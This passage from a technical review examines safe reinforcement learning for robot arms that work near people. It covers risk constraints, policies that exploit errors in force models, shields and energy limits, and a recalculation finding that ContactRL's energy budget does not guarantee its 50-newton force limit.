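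Ray and colleagues list two stricter kinds of constraint. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may exceed a threshold, but not by how much. The other kind limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average total cost over the worst fraction of episodes. In this example, the average over the worst 1% is 4, so the policy fails. But if the same impact occurs only once in 10,000 episodes, the worst 1% contains 100 episodes, the average falls to 0.04 and the policy passes. Lee and colleagues considered this measure for their arm but left it for later work because it requires a more complicated critic (the network that estimates future reward or cost) and more tuning.

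Testing has the same difficulty with rare events. To show with 95% confidence that violations happen in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. A tester can run that many in simulation, but hardly with volunteers. Average cost is still a common measure, and Yu and colleagues reported in November 2026 that their method met its mean-cost budgets in all six settings they tested. A policy that works near people therefore still needs a safety filter.

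### How a policy can exploit errors in the model

A designer who sets one speed by hand may happen to pick a posture where the model is wrong. Training is more likely to find such a posture, because it searches a huge number of motions for those that earn the most reward at the lowest calculated cost. Where the model underestimates the force, the robot can move faster at the same calculated cost, so the search tends to favor those motions.

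The two-link arm with 4 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the tip shows how large the effect can be. The half-mass rule gives 2.5 kg in every posture, so a cost based on it allows 1.15 metres per second towards a free chest. The true reflected mass depends on posture and direction:

| Motion of the tip | Reflected mass (kg) | Predicted force at 1.15 m/s (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Across the forearm | 1 | 180 |
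| Along the forearm, elbow at a right angle | 5 | 384 |
| Along the forearm, elbow 30 degrees from straight | 17 | 628 |

All three motions have zero cost. If reaching with a nearly straight arm saves time, the policy will learn to do it, even though the force is more than twice the 280-newton limit. Including the reflected mass in the cost would instead train the policy to favour postures where that mass is low, for the same reason that Mansfeld and colleagues swing the elbow of a seven-jointed arm. But the reflected mass can be wrong too. If the robot model omits the rotors, the policy will tend to use the joints where this error is largest.

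A policy can also exploit errors in direction. The cost counts only motion towards the person, so the policy may learn to sweep closely past a hand at high speed. If the hand is 10 cm away and the tracking system misplaces it by 3 cm, the calculated direction can be off by about 17 degrees. An arm that seems to pass sideways at 1.5 metres per second may then be approaching the hand at 0.45 metres per second, a speed at which the model predicts a contact force of 290 newtons for the Panda and a held hand.

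Tools add a similar problem. Zanella and colleagues point out that an attached tool can reduce the contact area and so lower the safe force. A cost with a fixed force limit does not train the policy to turn the blunt side of the tool towards the person.

Researchers have had to guard against this kind of behaviour in other tasks. *DexSynRefine* (2026), which trains robot hands to manipulate objects, penalises contact forces on the arm and on every part of the hand except the fingertips, partly to keep the policy from exploiting spurious collisions in the simulator. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what is wanted, because a badly designed cost produces an unsafe policy. They reply that people can help to correct costs as well as rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from one task to the next. Even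 if the rule carries over, the calculation behind it must be redone for each robot and payload because their masses differ.

A designer can randomly vary the masses and positions during training and penalize the policy for the highest plausible force. It also helps to test the finished policy with a force gauge, or at least with a more detailed model than the one used in training, because a test with the same model will miss the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

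### Learning with the standard, a shield or an energy limit

Gabrielli and Secchi (2021), in *An actor-critic strategy for a safe and efficient human robot collaboration*, used deep reinforcement learning to build the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into a robot's control. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. Gabrielli and Secchi argue that applying the specification as an afterthought makes a robot slow and inefficient, and they validated their strategy experimentally.

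*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) leaves the limit out of the learning problem. The benchmark has eight simulated tasks in which a robot works with a person, whose movements come from motion-capture recordings. An earlier version of SARA shield checks the policy's commands. Each command lasts about 200 milliseconds, and in the experiments the shield ran 25 times per command. In most tasks, the shield stops the robot before contact. In the two handover tasks, it allows contact but first slows the robot to 5 mm per second.

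That speed is extremely cautious. For the Panda and a held hand, the two-body model predicts a contact force of about 3 newtons at that speed, and the quasi-static limit would allow a speed more than 40 times as high. The policy receives no cost for speed near the person, but it can learn indirectly to avoid triggering the shield, because every intervention delays the task.

Thumm and colleagues trained policies on six of the tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. With an extra reward for imitating a hand-written expert, the policy succeeded almost every time at picking and placing, and did better than the expert. No policy learned to stack blocks with a person or take an object from them. The researchers attribute these failures to the difficult manipulation and the complex human movement. We can't tell from the experiments how much the slow contact contributed, because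 the benchmark didn't include a handover with a looser limit.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, use a limit both during training and as a filter. They multiply the robot's contact force by its velocity to get the power p, and scale each command by:

γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(pΔt))

P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in a tank, and Δt is the length of a control step. If the limit is 5 watts and the robot is about to use 10, the controller halves the command. Exceeding the limit also brings a penalty and may end the training episode. The policy adjusts the shape of a smooth path, called a movement primitive, instead of choosing each velocity separately, and a springy controller follows that path.

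In tests of this approach, a Panda pushed boxes and slid a plastic rod through a maze it had not encountered before. In the real maze, the policy with smooth paths succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for a policy that chose a velocity at each step. The force at the wrist stayed below 8.5 newtons 95% of the time with smooth paths and below 11.2 newtons without them. Both policies had the energy tank, so the difference comes from the smoother paths. The power still exceeded its limit 2.3% of the time with smooth paths and 3.1% without.

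These tests involved no people, and a limit on power would not control an impact with a person. An arm moving through empty space at constant speed needs almost no power, but it may have enough kinetic energy to injure a hand. Scaling the commands after contact is too late to reduce the first peak in force.

### ContactRL

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to make contact deliberately. The robot, a small six-jointed UR3e arm with a two-fingered gripper, picks up a screw or another small object from a person's open palm. The researchers set a limit of 50 newtons for the force on the hand, well below the standard's limit of 140 newtons for lasting contact.

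ContactRL has no separate cost. Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- The reach term gives 500 points when the gripper reaches the object and otherwise subtracts the distance to the hand.
- The safety term depends on the contact force F_N and is zero without contact.
- The jerk term penalises abrupt changes from one step to the next.
- The proximity term encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it.

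The paper gives separate formulas for the safety term below and above 50 newtons, but both simplify to 50 − F_N. Each extra newton lowers the term by the same amount on either side of the limit, so the reward encourages gentle contact without treating 50 newtons as a boundary. The final version doubles this term, which brings the total from the first two terms to 500 + 2(50 − F_N) points for a contact. That total stays positive up to 300 newtons.

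Training used SAC in the PyBullet simulator, with a flat 0.5 kg plate as the hand. In 1,000 test episodes, a policy trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of cases. Adding the safety term lowered this to 13%, and using all four terms lowered it to 0.2%. The policy without the proximity term still approached too abruptly, which fits the argument that a force signal at contact is not enough and that training must also encourage the policy to slow down beforehand.

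The researchers compared the final version with CPO and with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a learned price to SAC:

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Time for the task (s) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| Mean force (N) | 9.9 | 6.1 | 14.8 |
| Standard deviation of force (N) | 14.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Violations | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Listed violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |

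ContactRL succeeded far more often than SAC-Lagrangian or CPO, but it had no fewer violations than SAC-Lagrangian. One violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1%, not 0.2%, and with so few events the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. CPO had the lowest mean force of the three methods but the most violations, so mean force can be a misleading measure of safety.

For the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that smooths the commands, followed by a shield based on a control barrier function. The shield limits the kinetic energy ½mv² to 0.30 joules, with m set to 0.93 kg. If a command would exceed that limit, the shield reduces the speed but keeps the direction.

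Twelve people then took part in 360 handovers, with five objects, two hand positions and three repeats of each combination. The force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95% of them. Most readings were below 3. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest typical forces and the cube the lowest. (The statistics for these comparisons have the degrees of freedom of a test with eight people, not twelve, but this does not affect the measured forces.)

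### Does the shield keep the force below 50 newtons?

Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy limit guarantees a contact force of at most 50 newtons. They reason that force depends on how quickly momentum changes. But an energy limit implies a force limit only if the stiffness is known, and they give no stiffness for the hand. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, combines their mass and energy budget with the standard's values for a hand, a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre.

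With 0.30 joules, a mass of 0.93 kg may move at √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or 0.80 metres per second. The two-body model then gives:

| | Free hand | Held hand |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted force at 0.80 m/s (N) | 133 | 212 |
| Speed that would produce 50 N (m/s) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Robot's kinetic energy at that speed (J) | 0.042 | 0.017 |

The budget is therefore about 7 times too large for a free hand and 18 times too large for a held one. A held hand would need a stiffness of about 4 newtons per millimetre for 0.30 joules to produce only 50 newtons. A palm with a relaxed arm behind it gives way more than a hand on a bench, but the shield's guarantee cannot depend on that.

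The paper's combined mass of 0.93 kg for the arm and gripper is also doubtful, because the gripper alone weighs roughly that much. If the arm added 2 kg at the point of contact, the predicted force at the same speed would be 155 newtons on a free hand and 376 newtons on a held one. The force on the held hand would exceed even the standard's transient limit of 280 newtons.

The simulation might not have revealed the problem. If the simulator spreads the impulse over a 1/60-second step, a 0.93 kg gripper hitting the 0.5 kg plate at 0.80 metres per second produces a reading of only about 16 newtons.

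The low forces in the handovers are still evidence, but mainly of how the policy and the people behaved. In the two-body model, 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to a contact speed of 0.06 metres per second for the 0.93 kg mass. The robot probably touched the palms at a few centimetres per second, far below the speed at which the shield would intervene. Participants were told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In a separate test, only half of the robot's reaches ended within a centimetre of the target.

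The readings may be somewhat too low. The sensor sits in the wrist, behind the gripper, so it does not register the part of the impact force that slows the gripper. With 2 kg behind the sensor and 0.93 kg in front, a reading of 10 newtons would mean about 15 newtons at the palm. The sensor also took a reading only every 4 milliseconds, while the force on a free hand would peak after about 3.5 milliseconds, so it could miss the maximum of a brief force. Neither effect seems large enough to hide a force of 50 newtons in ordinary trials.

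The trials support the claim that this policy usually takes small objects from a cooperative person gently. They provide little evidence about rare failures. If the policy exceeded the limit in 0.2% of handovers, there would still be a 49% chance of seeing no violation in 360 handovers. To test the shield, the researchers would have to command the arm to hit a force gauge at more than 0.80 metres per second and let the shield slow it down.
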